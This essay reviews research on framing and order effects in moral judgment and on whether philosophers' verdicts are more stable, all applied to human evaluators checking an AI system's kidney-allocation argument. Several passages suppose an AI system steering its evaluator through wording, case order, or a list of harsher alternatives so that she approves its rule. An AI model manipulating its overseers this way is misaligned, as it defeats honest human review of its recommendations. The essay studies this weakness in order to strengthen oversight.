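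Describing both the good and bad outcomes of each option doesn't reliably remove the framing effect. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, compared 81 pairs of descriptions and concluded that part of the effect comes from mentioning only the good outcomes in one version and only the bad ones in the other, but part of it remained. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, confirmed this with 1,697 people, 477 of whom chose between fully described options.

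So Mandel is probably right about some readers, but his explanation doesn't account for the whole effect. Even where he is right, an evaluator who reads the AI system's "200" as "at least 200" when it means "exactly 200" will approve a better programme than the one on offer. The students in Royzman's study did something similar when they judged a riskier version of Julie and Mark's story than the one they had read.

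People can also learn something from a speaker's choice of words. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* argues that breaking a rule of rationality in a contrived experiment doesn't show that people will do badly in their natural environment. For example, a surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive an operation may be hinting that she recommends it, and a patient who takes the hint may do well. But taking the hint helps only if the speaker has good judgment and good intentions. An evaluator checking an AI system's recommendation can't treat the system's hints as evidence that the recommendation is sound.

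### From an average effect to a share of verdicts

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 109 articles covering 146 experiments and 49,564 participants. Each experiment described the same moral options both positively and negatively. In most experiments, separate groups saw the two descriptions, and there the wording shifted judgments by an average of 0.50 standard deviations, conventionally considered a medium effect in psychology.

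The results varied far more than chance would explain. McDonald and colleagues' estimate of that variation implies that about 95% of the true effects lie between −0.1 and 1.1, if they follow a bell curve. Wording therefore made almost no difference in some experiments and mattered about twice as much as average in others.

The published average of 0.50 is probably too high. Few small studies reported small effects, and many results were only just statistically significant, which suggests that journals or researchers had left out weaker results. When McDonald and colleagues used a standard correction that adds estimates for the missing studies, the average fell to 0.22. That figure is imprecise because the correction relies on guesses about the missing studies, but it is probably closer to the truth than 0.50.

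We also know much less about other moral questions than the number of experiments suggests. McDonald and colleagues compared 243 effects from separate groups by scenario, and 207 of them came from the disease problem or a modified version of it. Only 25 came from scenarios in which no lives were at risk, though the average of those effects, 0.43, was not reliably different from the rest.

To see how many verdicts such a shift could change, suppose people's support for an act follows a bell curve, each person approves if their support is above some cut-off, and better wording raises everyone's support by the same amount. The table shows how many would still approve under the worse wording.

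| Approve under the better wording | Approve under the worse wording, effect of 0.50 | Approve under the worse wording, effect of 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 51% |
| 75% | 57% | 68% |
| 90% | 78% | 86% |
| 99% | 97% | 98% |

An effect of 0.50 changes at most about 20 verdicts in 100, and an effect of 0.22 at most about 9. By the earlier formula, gaps that large imply average error rates of at least about 10% and 4%. The changes are largest when people are evenly split and very small when nearly everyone agrees, so verdicts on rules that nearly everyone would find monstrous should be fairly stable. But a transplant authority rarely needs ten pages of argument to reject such a rule, and the evaluator will spend most of the hour on closer calls, where verdicts shift more.

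The model assumes that better wording moves everyone in the same direction. If some people move the other way, the gap between the groups understates how many verdicts change. For a similar reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers also need to show both versions to the same person to measure the full extent of framing effects.

### Why the switch looks worse after the push

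Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill found in 1996 that people were more willing to turn a trolley away from five people and toward one when the choice was described as saving the five than when it was described as killing the one, although everyone knew that turning it would do both. They also found that verdicts on this case could depend on which cases people had read before it.

*Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) collects later results on order. In a 2008 experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, 94% of people found it acceptable to turn the trolley if they judged the switch case first, but only 78% did if they had just judged the push case. Order made no significant difference to verdicts on the push, which 46% found acceptable after the switch case and 48% before it.

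Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) found a larger effect with a series of five trolley cases. When the cases ran from most to least acceptable, 32% of people said it was wrong to turn the trolley, compared with 68% when the order was reversed. For pushing the man, the figures were 76% and 80%. Each order had only 25 participants, so the difference for turning the trolley was between 8 people and 17. But Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, found the same asymmetry with 162 people. Judging the push first lowered ratings of turning the trolley by 0.60 standard deviations, while judging the turn first had no detectable effect on ratings of the push.

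One explanation is that imagining the push upsets people, and they are still upset when they judge the switch case. On this account, people who start with the switch case calmly count lives, but the push then provokes a reaction strong enough to override that calm.

Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann proposed in 2014 that people instead carry over a way of seeing the causes from one case to the next. In their account, the man's death in the push case is a step on the only path from the act to saving the five, so people can't think about the rescue without thinking about the killing. The switch case has two paths from the lever, one to the five survivors and one to the single death, and people normally focus on the first. After the push case, they look for a path from the act to a death, and the switch case has one. People who start with the switch case look for a path to the survivors that avoids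 a death, and the push case doesn't have one.

Mihailov and colleagues tested these explanations with stories about teacups. In one story, someone can pull a lever to divert a toy train from five cups towards one. In the other, he can save the cups from a toy truck only by throwing one of them at it. Among 311 people, the order of the stories still changed judgments about what he should do. Lingering distress is a hard way to explain this, because few people are upset by a broken teacup. But the effect now went both ways. People judged diverting the train to be worse after the truck story, and throwing a cup to be better after the train story. The causal theory doesn't predict that, and Mihailov and colleagues say they can't yet explain it.

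People who have just condemned the push may notice that turning the trolley also kills someone, in which case the change in verdict isn't simply a mistake. But people knew about the death in both orders, so if being reminded of it should change their verdict, those who judged the switch first got it wrong. Either way, one of the orders leads some people to a worse judgment.

Order also affects more ordinary comparisons. In a 1996 experiment by Haidt and Jonathan Baron, people read two versions of a story in which a man selling a used car lies about a defect. The buyer is a stranger in one version and a friend in the other. Of those who read the stranger version first, 88% rated the lie to the friend as worse, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first.

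An AI system could therefore try to get the evaluator to reject a rival to its kidney rule by describing the surgeon who kills a healthy man for his organs just before it describes the rival. Making something terrible look acceptable would probably be harder, since the verdict on pushing the man off the bridge barely changed. But most of what she has to judge about kidney allocation is closer in seriousness to lying about a car, and verdicts on milder cases may move in either direction. She can't assume that training in philosophy would protect her, since order affects some professional philosophers' verdicts too.

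### Can a bad smell change a verdict?

Disgust at something unrelated to the case, such as a foul smell or a dirty desk, seems to change moral verdicts little, if at all. Some psychologists have claimed that it makes people condemn others more harshly. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled 50 published and unpublished studies and found an average effect of only 0.11 standard deviations. By the same calculation as before, this could change about 4 verdicts in 100. After they corrected for publication bias, the effect was −0.01, which is effectively zero.

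Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, pooled 101 studies and found an effect of 0.40, with little sign of publication bias. But nearly half of the studies only measured correlations, and 40 of the 101 looked at how easily people feel disgust in general. Easily disgusted people may hold stricter moral views for many reasons, so these correlations don't show that a passing smell would change anyone's verdict. Salvo and colleagues also searched only peer-reviewed publications in English, so they would have missed unpublished failed experiments.

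In the 61 studies of temporary disgust, the average effect was 0.30. Unpleasant tastes, smells and other sensations had an effect of 0.41, but disgusting surroundings had almost none (0.05), and washing or reminders of cleanliness had none. The two reviews still disagree about temporary disgust, but Landy and Goodwin's result seems more reliable because they looked only at experiments and included unpublished ones. A strong smell or taste might have some effect, though.

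A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog similarly accepts that framing effects are real but says we should reconsider the older idea that many small things, including a room's decor, influence people's judgments. The evaluator can probably stop worrying about her surroundings and pay more attention to who wrote the summary she is reading.

### Is it enough if four verdicts in five survive?

*Framing Moral Intuitions*, by the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), uses framing effects to argue against trusting moral intuition by itself. In Demaree-Cotton's summary of the argument, wording and order can change what we judge without changing what is right, so a process that responds to them is unreliable. Since these effects occur in many circumstances, and we ought to know that they do, an intuition in those circumstances isn't justified unless we can also infer it from something else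 we believe.

Demaree-Cotton replies that whether a moral intuition is justified depends on how often an irrelevant change would alter the verdict. In the statistically significant results she collected, the gap between groups averaged about 20 percentage points, so she estimates that about 80% of verdicts would have survived the change. Sinnott-Armstrong had said a belief with a 45% chance of being wrong isn't justified. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% is high enough for a moral intuition to count as justified until someone gives a reason to doubt it.

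She left out the disease problem because Tversky and Kahneman asked which programme people favoured, not which was morally right. McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, counted it as a moral judgment. They criticize her for missing many published studies and for treating the gap between two groups as the chance that one person would change their verdict. Yet their uncorrected average of 0.50 also implies a gap of about 20 percentage points when opinion is evenly split, and their corrected figure implies a smaller one. Both sides could accept that roughly 80% to 90% of verdicts stay the same after a typical change of wording and still disagree about whether that is enough.

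Andow adds that framing can change how strongly someone holds a view without changing her answer. This matters for reflective equilibrium, where people usually give up the belief they hold less firmly when two beliefs conflict. If an AI system described the extra people in Parfit's argument as "glad to be alive", Ruth might become less sure that adding them makes the world worse. She might then accept the huge population, even though none of her answers had changed before that step.

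A ten-page argument also gives its author many chances to choose the wording. If a verdict depends on three descriptions, and each has an independent 20% chance of changing it, the chance that none does is about 51%. Demaree-Cotton raises this worry but says nobody had yet tested how several frames combine. Some frames might cancel out in ordinary writing, but an author who wants approval will try to make them all favor the same verdict.

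It is also unclear whether everyone is swayed some of the time or some people are swayed nearly all of the time. A developer could avoid hiring very easily swayed evaluators if it could identify them, but choosing different people won't help much if everyone is moderately susceptible.

McDonald and colleagues say that how much unreliability is acceptable depends on what is at stake. A small chance of error may not matter in a thought experiment, but moral mistakes can be very serious in real life, and then people shouldn't trust an intuition without independent confirmation. *Sinnott-Armstrong's empirical challenge to moral intuitionism* objects to the assumption that a high average error rate applies to each particular moral belief. The objection seems right. Russ Shafer-Landau says that no change of wording would alter his belief that it is wrong to torture a child, and Demaree-Cotton notes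 that framing has less effect on strongly held attitudes outside ethics. We shouldn't assume that the belief about torture is as likely to be wrong as a close judgement between two disease programmes.

For the evaluator, this suggests trusting her firmest verdicts and seeking independent confirmation of the closer ones when much depends on them. The argument she is checking can't provide it, because the same system chose both the reasons and the words. A colleague who read the same summary can't provide much, since the wording may have moved them both in the same direction. She could ask whether the verdict follows from a principle she already accepts, consult someone who read the facts in a different form, or reword the question and answer it again, though each check uses up some of her hour.

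## Are professional philosophers' moral verdicts more stable?

The transplant authority could give the kidney argument to a professor of moral philosophy instead. She has spent years inventing and criticizing cases like the surgeon and the footbridge, and an AI developer looking for evaluators would think of people like her first. If her verdicts hold steady when other people's shift, the developer can make its checks more stable just by hiring people like her.

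The expertise defence is the claim that trained philosophers' intuitions escape distortions found in lay people's. Philosophers first used it to defend their own methods against experiments on undergraduates. They argued that we shouldn't distrust ethicists because students are easily swayed, just as we don't distrust mathematicians because lay people have poor intuitions about infinite sets. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, point out that the defence works only if philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are less affected by irrelevant factors.

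Jonathan Weinberg and three colleagues objected in 2010 that philosophers don't get the feedback that produces expertise elsewhere. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, agree, though they note that people still put moral experts in charge of ethics boards. The vast majority of philosophers in the worldwide survey *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* nevertheless believed in moral expertise, but they agreed more about their skill in analysing moral problems than about their skill in judging them.

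### Verdicts that move principles

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people without an advanced degree. Participants judged several pairs of cases. One pair resembled the switch and push cases. In another, a drunk driver hits either a tree or a girl. In a third, someone either snatches a life vest from a drowning person or fails to offer his own.

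In *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (Schwitzgebel, 2011), the order of the cases affected philosophers overall about as much as it affected everyone else. The share of philosophers who gave the switch and the push the same rating was 54% when they judged the switch first and 73% when they judged the push first. Among those with a doctorate and a background in ethics, the figures were 50% and 75%.

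At the end of the study, the researchers asked whether using one person's death as a means of saving several is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. They counted "worse" as endorsing the doctrine of double effect. By then all the philosophers had seen the same cases, but 62% of those who had judged the switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had judged the push first.

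The gap grew when the order of the drunk-driving cases pushed philosophers in the same direction, either toward distinguishing paired cases or toward treating them alike. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 70% endorsed double effect when the order of both pairs encouraged distinctions and 28% when both discouraged them. Among ethicists with doctorates, the figures were 62% and 29%. The order of the cases seems to have changed many specialists' answers about a doctrine they had probably taught.

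The order of the stories had no such effect on the answers of people without philosophical training, perhaps because they didn't connect the abstract question with the stories they had read earlier. Philosophers did see the connection, which may have made their answers less stable. Schwitzgebel thinks philosophical skill in cases like these shows up mostly as skill in finding principles to justify verdicts that have other causes.

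A reader of his post, Jeremy Pierce, objected that looking for the principle behind one's verdicts may be the right way to do ethics. Reflective equilibrium does tell people to adjust their principles to fit their verdicts. But if the order in which a philosopher saw the cases produced her verdicts, following this method will carry the error into her principles. An evaluator who then checks a verdict against a principle she has just adopted to fit it may mistake one piece of evidence for two independent ones.

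### A second test, with time to think

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then tried to eliminate the effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Nearly all the philosophers had doctorates, and 104 were professors specializing in ethics.

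Half the participants were told to reflect before answering by considering arguments on both sides and imagining how they would respond to different versions or descriptions of the case. They also had to wait at least 15 seconds after reading each case. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, twice as long as the other participants.

Every participant judged the switch case and either a push case or a drop case, in random order. In the drop case, someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the path of the boxcar. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

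They then read about two disasters, modelled on the disease problem. In one, a disease threatened 800 people, and participants chose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. In the other, a nuclear meltdown threatened 600. Each participant read one disaster described in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths.

| What changed | Philosophers | Other academics |
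|---|---|---|
| Chose the gamble when the first disaster counted deaths | 79% | 83% |
| Chose the gamble when it counted lives saved | 32% | 43% |

The gap between the two descriptions was 47 points for philosophers and 40 for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. If one of the options was right, a 47-point gap means that philosophers were wrong at least 23.5% of the time, averaged across the two descriptions.

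For the second disaster, whichever description people read, their choices moved towards those of participants who had read the opposite description first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman think this counts against Mandel's view that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", because the wording was the same whether people read it first or second. They also expect experts on framing to know that the numbers were exact.

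Order affected the boxcar cases too. Among all participants, 24% gave the push and the switch the same rating when they judged the switch first, and 45% did when they judged it second. For the drop and the switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. On average, participants rated turning the boxcar 3.2 (slightly good) when it came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second.

People who had to reflect were less likely to rate the two boxcar cases the same (39%, compared with 54% of the others), but the order of the cases affected their ratings about as much as it affected the others'.

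The researchers also found no kind of expertise that made verdicts more stable. Of the philosophers, 77% knew the trolley problem and double effect, 40% said they already had a stable opinion about them, and 20% claimed expertise. None of these groups was detectably less affected by order, and the philosophers who claimed to know about framing were no less affected by framing. A developer therefore can't find steady evaluators just by asking candidates whether their views are stable.

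The order of the cases affected ethics specialists' ratings more than other philosophers'. Among specialists, the share who rated the two boxcar cases alike was 26% in one order and 56% in the other, compared with 42% and 52% among other philosophers. But this comparison included only 99 specialists. If they were split about evenly between the two orders, the true shift could plausibly have been anywhere from about 12 to 48 points. The study is good evidence that order affects specialists too, but it isn't good evidence that specializing in ethics makes people's verdicts less stable.

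These subgroup tests could also have missed real benefits. If order had no effect on a group of 99 experts and moved everyone else by 10 points, a test would usually fail to detect the difference. The comparison between philosophers and other academics was much more likely to detect a difference, but even there, order had a slightly smaller effect on whether philosophers rated the boxcar cases alike (p = 0.08). Philosophers could still have a modest advantage.

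### The doctrine that didn't move again

The most striking result from 2012 didn't replicate. In the second study, 59% of philosophers endorsed double effect when they had judged the switch case first and 62% when they had judged it second, a small difference in the opposite direction from the 2012 result.

The researchers had changed the experiment by telling half the participants to reflect, dropping the drunk-driving and life-vest cases, and asking everyone about disasters before asking about double effect. A third of the philosophers also knew about earlier experiments on philosophers and trolley problems. Only 66 philosophers saw the push version without being told to reflect and without knowing about that research. They endorsed double effect about equally often in either order, but the group was so small that the results were also compatible with the original 16-point gap.

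Philosophers' other principles may still change with the cases they read. Philosophers who had read about the drop were more likely than those who had read about the push to say that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way was morally *better* than harming them impersonally (32% against 22%). It's hard to see why reading a different story should change anyone's answer. Still, after the failed replication, the evidence that order changes philosophers' verdicts is much stronger than the evidence that it changes their principles.

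### When the person at the switch is you

Tobia and colleagues tested another factor that seems morally irrelevant, whether a case is about "you" or someone else. They gave 62 philosophers and 40 undergraduates a story by Bernard Williams, in which a captain about to execute 20 captives offers a visitor the chance to save 19 of them by shooting the other one. They also gave 49 philosophers the switch case and compared their answers with those of undergraduates in a 2008 study by Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz.

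| Question | Undergraduates | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Must **you** shoot the captive? | 19% yes | 36% yes |
| Must **Jim** shoot the captive? | 53% yes | 9% yes |
| May **you** turn the trolley? | 65% yes | 89% yes |
| May **John** turn the trolley? | 90% yes | 64% yes |

Philosophers' intuitions differed from the students', as the expertise defence requires, but were no more stable. The students more often judged an act obligatory or permissible when the story was about someone else, while the philosophers did so more often when it was about themselves.

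A charitable explanation is that philosophers know morally relevant things about themselves that they don't know about a stranger called John. Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* credits this point to Demaree-Cotton in a footnote. Tobia and colleagues had anticipated such replies. They answered that someone who says, for example, that philosophers have better motives than Jim must show that philosophers believe this and that it is true.

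The effect may not exist, though. Only about 25 philosophers read each version of the switch case, so a few different answers would have changed the result greatly. A larger study later found no sign of the effect in philosophers or lay people.

### Some effects are weaker in ethicists

In that larger study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann gave expert moral philosophers and lay people five moral scenarios, each written to exploit a different bias. They registered their plan in advance and chose biases they thought were likely to replicate.

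In one scenario, a shark is swimming towards five people. Carl, standing on a pier, can make loud noises to draw the shark towards him, but it would then kill a fisherman swimming in its path. Participants said how far they agreed that Carl should make the noises, "which will result in" either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed. The ending clearly affected lay people's answers but had no significant effect on the philosophers'.

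Of the five scenarios, only a version of the disease problem affected the philosophers by the usual statistical standard. Two others affected them by a looser standard. One used people's habit of putting costs into separate mental accounts, and the other added a decoy option to make another option look better. By that looser standard, four of the five scenarios affected lay people. The scenario that compared "you" with someone else affected neither group.

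*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgements* (Wiegmann and Horvath 2020), an earlier version of the paper, concludes that the philosophers were less biased than lay people in two of the five scenarios, the shark and the disease. The difference in the disease scenario was fairly secure (p = 0.006). The difference in the shark scenario would not have been statistically significant after correcting for having tested five scenarios, though Horvath and Wiegmann think it would probably replicate. Averaged over all five, the philosophers' bias was smaller, but not by a statistically significant amount.

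The result for the disease problem conflicts with the 2015 study, in which philosophers were affected at least as much as other academics. The two studies used different wording and different groups of people. Horvath and Wiegmann tested experts in moral philosophy, whereas most of the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study did not specialize in ethics and were compared with other highly educated people. Ethicists may have an advantage over the general public but not over other people with doctorates.

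The shark scenario suggests that this advantage might lie in understanding the case. One reader proposed that lay people take "will result in the fisherman being killed" as a hint that Carl wants to kill him. Horvath and Wiegmann answered that nothing in the story supports this, so if lay people do read it that way, philosophers understand the case better. That skill would be useful to someone checking a ten-page argument, but it may not extend far. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* describes a study that found differences in how philosophers and lay people use language, but those differences didn't make philosophers less prone to a closely related bias.

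Horvath and Wiegmann say their findings give little support to the expertise defence, because nobody can tell without experiments which biases philosophers will resist. They think a more limited defence might succeed if experiments show that ethicists are less prone to a specific bias under particular conditions. A developer could use such results, but would need a great many of them.

### Extra options can make pushing acceptable

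The two researchers had also worked with Karina Meyer on a manipulation suggested by the philosopher Peter Unger. He thought people would become more willing to push the man off the footbridge if they considered more alternatives. In the resulting case, nine people are in danger. The agent's options include pushing one person in front of the train, dropping two people through a trapdoor, sending another train into the first, which would kill four people, and doing nothing.

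*Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* reports that professional ethicists were no less susceptible than lay people to the effect of adding extra options to a footbridge case. According to Kauppinen, 32% of the ethicists who judged an ordinary version first, with nine people on the track, found pushing acceptable, compared with 55% of those who had first judged the case with six options.

The verdict on the push had looked like one of the most stable. Judging the switch first hardly changes it, yet adding a list of alternatives that nobody needs to choose changed the answers of at least 23% of ethicists. A verdict's stability therefore depends on which manipulation is tried. An AI system could try to win approval for a harsh kidney rule by listing it beside four harsher ones. The philosopher on the panel might find the rule more acceptable as a result, and might even take the longer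 list as a sign of thoroughness.

People may also learn from the extra options that the number of lives at stake matters more than they had realized. If so, the ethicists who saw only the footbridge case misjudged it, even though they had probably thought about it for years.

### Why didn't they just remember their answers?

It is odd that these experiments worked on philosophers. Peter Singer, for example, wouldn't need to consult his intuitions if someone asked him whether people who would save a drowning child must also give to the distant poor. He would repeat the answer he has defended for decades.

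Rini's main criticism of the early studies, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, is that philosophers already know the trolley cases. She therefore expects them to report the opinions they formed long ago, whatever order the cases come in, even if their intuitions were badly distorted when they formed those opinions. Order did affect some of their answers, and she argues that those participants were probably not doing what the researchers assumed. They may have lied about their qualifications, hurried through the questions or never settled on an answer. Or they may know that their reactions vary and avoid relying on them.

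Rini also notes that philosophers might have better intuitions than other people, or might have equally shaky ones but use them better, by discarding the doubtful ones and relying only on considered judgments. An experiment that collects first reactions tests only the first kind of expertise. Most philosophers may also have been unaffected by order. From the gaps between groups, Rini estimates that order changed how 42% of the philosophers and 34% of the ethicists answered about double effect in 2012. Estimates based on such gaps are minimums, so the true shares could be higher.

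Schwitzgebel and Cushman saw an early draft of her paper and designed their second study partly to answer it. That is why they asked about familiarity, expertise and stable opinions, and made half the participants wait. If her explanations were right, order should have mattered less to people who said they knew the cases and had a settled view, but it didn't. Schwitzgebel also thinks lying is unlikely, since most philosophers in the first study took part within days of an email sent through their departments and spent long enough on each case to have read it properly.

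Buckwalter's *Comment on "How not to test for philosophical expertise"* says more bluntly that Rini gives no evidence for the empirical assumptions behind her objection. That seems too harsh, because it was reasonable to expect experts to remember their own opinions, even though many of them turned out not to.

Rini has since replied that a survey question about "stable" opinions is a poor test, because few professionals like to call their own views unstable and they may not know what the researcher means by the word. She would rather test philosophers on the particular intuitions they rely on in their published work and believe to be reliable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that the order of the cases would change the verdicts of someone like Thomson, who wrote some of the most influential papers on trolleys. A developer could hire only philosophers at that level, but there are very few.

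Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, argue that order effects alone don't discredit intuition, because order also affects judgments based on sight and hearing. If any order effect made a source of evidence worthless, we would have to stop trusting our eyes and ears. They add that people may learn something from the first case that properly changes their view of the second. Schwitzgebel accepts the point about perception but says that what matters is how large and how common the effects are. He also doubts, rightly it seems, that specialists learned anything new from two stories they already knew.

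### What stayed the same

The 2015 study also found some stability in the verdicts of both philosophers and non-philosophers. Only 2% of participants rated turning the boxcar as worse than pushing or dropping someone in front of it. The push averaged 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second, both well above the highest average for turning the boxcar. Order changed how bad turning the boxcar seemed, and whether people saw any difference between the two acts, but it almost never reversed which one they thought was worse.

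The philosopher Joshua Knobe has argued since 2019 that this kind of stability is the more surprising discovery. Early experimental philosophers expected intuitions about cases to vary a great deal between cultures, age groups and situations. Knobe reviewed many later studies and concluded that the patterns in people's intuitions are mostly the same across groups and change little with the situation. Some framing and order effects are real, but many other reported effects have failed to replicate, including the one on philosophers of describing a case with "you" rather than "John".

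His argument is about people in general, so it gives no reason to prefer philosophers as evaluators. It is also about patterns, such as people judging the push more harshly than the switch. An evaluator usually has to decide whether one particular rule is acceptable, and a fairly small shift in her judgment can change that answer without changing the pattern. But her answer is probably steadier if she asks which of two kidney rules treats the former donor worse than if she asks whether either rule is fair enough.

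### From puzzle cases to written arguments

Kauppinen thinks we can learn little about how philosophers work from experiments in which they spend a minute rating boxcar stories, because the experiments take cases out of the arguments that give them a point. Thomson introduced her version of the switch case to test whether it is always worse to do harm than to allow it. A reader who knows that can see which details matter and compare the case with others that bear on the same question. Someone filling in an anonymous survey has no hypothesis in mind and nothing at stake, and may just want to finish.

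He also objects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked how bad each act was, whereas philosophers care about whether it is permissible. Someone can think two acts are both wrong but one is worse. The objection to their studies is fair, but the experiment with extra options asked whether pushing was acceptable, and the answers still changed.

Kauppinen suggests that cases like the switch case involve several conflicting moral reasons, and that people give more weight to whichever is most prominent. Judging the push case first draws attention to the reason not to harm people. If he is right, philosophers' verdicts should be more stable when they have all the main considerations in front of them, as they usually do when they write a paper. But whoever writes an argument decides which considerations are prominent. An evaluator reading ten pages from an AI system has more context than someone taking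 a survey, but the system supplied nearly all of that context.

Kauppinen credits Rini with identifying another drawback of context. Philosophers are best placed to judge a case when they know which theory it threatens, but they are also most likely then to favour the theory they already hold. For example, a utilitarian on the ethics panel will know that the former donor's case threatens the years rule.

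There is a little evidence about how the order of cases affects philosophical work. Michael Otsuka, a moral philosopher, has wondered whether it shaped opinion in the whole field. In Thomson's loop case, a bystander can turn a trolley onto a track that loops back towards the five, and the trolley will stop only if it hits a man on the loop. Many philosophers think it is permissible to turn the trolley, though this uses the man's body as a means. They first met the case alongside the ordinary switch case. Otsuka showed his students the footbridge case and then a looping version of it, before they had heard of the switch case. Most of those who raised a hand said that killing the man was wrong in both.

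If he is right, an ethicist could give the same verdict on the loop for 30 years, and pass any test of stability, because of the order in which her textbook printed the cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and found no strong link between the order of the cases and the authors' conclusions. This is reassuring, but authors choose the order themselves, often after they have made up their minds.

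Philosophers do seem to be better at some other parts of checking ethical reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1991 study by Deanna Kuhn in which philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. Philosophers also do unusually well on short mathematical puzzles with tempting wrong answers. These skills should help someone notice that "benefit" has changed its meaning partway through an argument, or that a conclusion depends on an unstated premise.

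Some defenders of expertise now make more specific claims about what it consists of. *Philosophical expertise under the microscope* argues that the defence partly succeeds once we are more precise about what philosophers are expert in. In *Philosophical Expertise Put to the Test*, Schindler and Saint-Germier (2022) distinguish the usual claim that experts are immune to distortion from the claim that they are better informed. The experiments are strong evidence against immunity, but a philosopher who is swayed by wording could still know more than other people about which objections to an argument need answering.

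None of the experiments described here had philosophers assess a long written argument, let alone the same argument in two wordings. Their quick verdicts may be a poor guide to how they would assess one, since a careful reader can go back, compare cases and notice what the author has done. But wherever the argument depends on a premise that only intuition can support, such as the claim that a year of life counts the same whoever lives it, a philosopher will have to make the kind of judgment that the experiments tested. The transplant authority has good reason to hire a philosopher to find those premises, but much less reason to give her verdict on them more weight than anyone else's.

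## Can better ways of asking fix the problem, and do they stay cheap?

If hiring a philosopher won't make verdicts much steadier, the transplant authority could change how it asks for them. It could show each evaluator the case in two wordings, ask again a week later, allow more time, add more evaluators or let them argue with one another. But checking has to take less work than deliberating, or the authority gains nothing by leaving the reasoning to an AI system.

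### Both wordings, same person

The authority could show an evaluator the same facts in two wordings and count her verdict only if it stays the same. This could exclude many verdicts. Of the philosophers whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested on the disease problem in 2015, 79% chose the gamble under one wording and 32% under the other. Suppose each of them had answered both versions, with neither answer affecting the other. At most 32% could have chosen the gamble both times, and at most 21% the sure option both times. So at most 53% could have given the same answer twice, and the verdicts of the remaining 47% or more would not have counted.

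That is an unusually large framing effect. With the average effects that McDonald and colleagues estimated, up to 80% or 90% of verdicts would stay the same when the framing changed.

Verdicts that pass the consistency test may still be wrong. If 53% of the philosophers had been consistent, 32 of every 53 who passed would have chosen the gamble and 21 the sure option. Removing the inconsistent philosophers would then lower the share of wrong answers from about 45% to 40% if the gamble is right, but raise it from about 56% to 60% if the sure option is right. Everyone removed gave one right answer and one wrong one, so removing them makes the more common view among the rest look better supported, whether or not it is correct.

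People also remember their first answer. Some will repeat it to look consistent, and others will let the first wording affect how they read the second, as happened in the 2015 study. Developers who use a model as the judge can show each version to a fresh copy of the model, but a human evaluator would need a break of days or weeks between versions.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested four types of moral framing effect by giving the same people both framings. They concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

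The authority could ask people to reconsider inconsistent verdicts instead of throwing them out. In the main experiment of *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people rated five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. People gave the two cases in a pair different ratings 62% of the time. They then rated all the cases again in one of three ways.

| How people saw the cases the second time | Fall in total inconsistency | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved | Inconsistent pairs unchanged |
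|---|---|---|---|
| On separate screens | 23% | 38% | 37% |
| Side by side | 38% | 52% | 25% |
| Side by side, after judging whether their own first answers were consistent | 48% | 51% | 29% |

Putting the cases side by side helped, and it takes almost no extra effort. Adding the extra prompt may have helped a little more, but the difference could be due to chance. People still left many inconsistencies uncorrected, including some they had openly recognized.

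We can't tell from this whether their verdicts improved, because someone who judges one case correctly and an equivalent case wrongly can become consistent by getting both wrong. The researchers also had to decide which cases were equivalent. That is easy for two wordings of the same facts, but telling the evaluator that passing over the former donor is equivalent to passing over any other patient answers the moral question for her.

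A side-by-side comparison is also not a neutral way to find out what someone really thinks. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports that moral judgments can fully reverse when people express them through a different task. The researchers take this as evidence that people construct at least some moral judgments on the spot.

The authority must also decide who writes the second wording. If the AI system writes both, it can choose two that favour its rule. An independent writer needs time to understand the argument well enough to restate it. Each additional irrelevant feature doubles the number of versions. Two wordings and two orders make four versions, and presenting each with and without a list of extra options makes eight.

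### The same question a week later

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, 288 people judged six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, with the characters' names changed the second time. On average, 14% of verdicts switched between "should" and "should not". The figure was 8% for a case in which a surgeon could kill one patient to save five, and 20% for one in which someone could redirect poisonous gas from five workers to one.

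Although 54% of participants reversed at least one verdict, only about 5% reversed three or more, so a developer couldn't solve the problem by dismissing a few erratic people. In a third round, participants who had changed a verdict were more likely than others to change it again, which looks more like wavering than learning.

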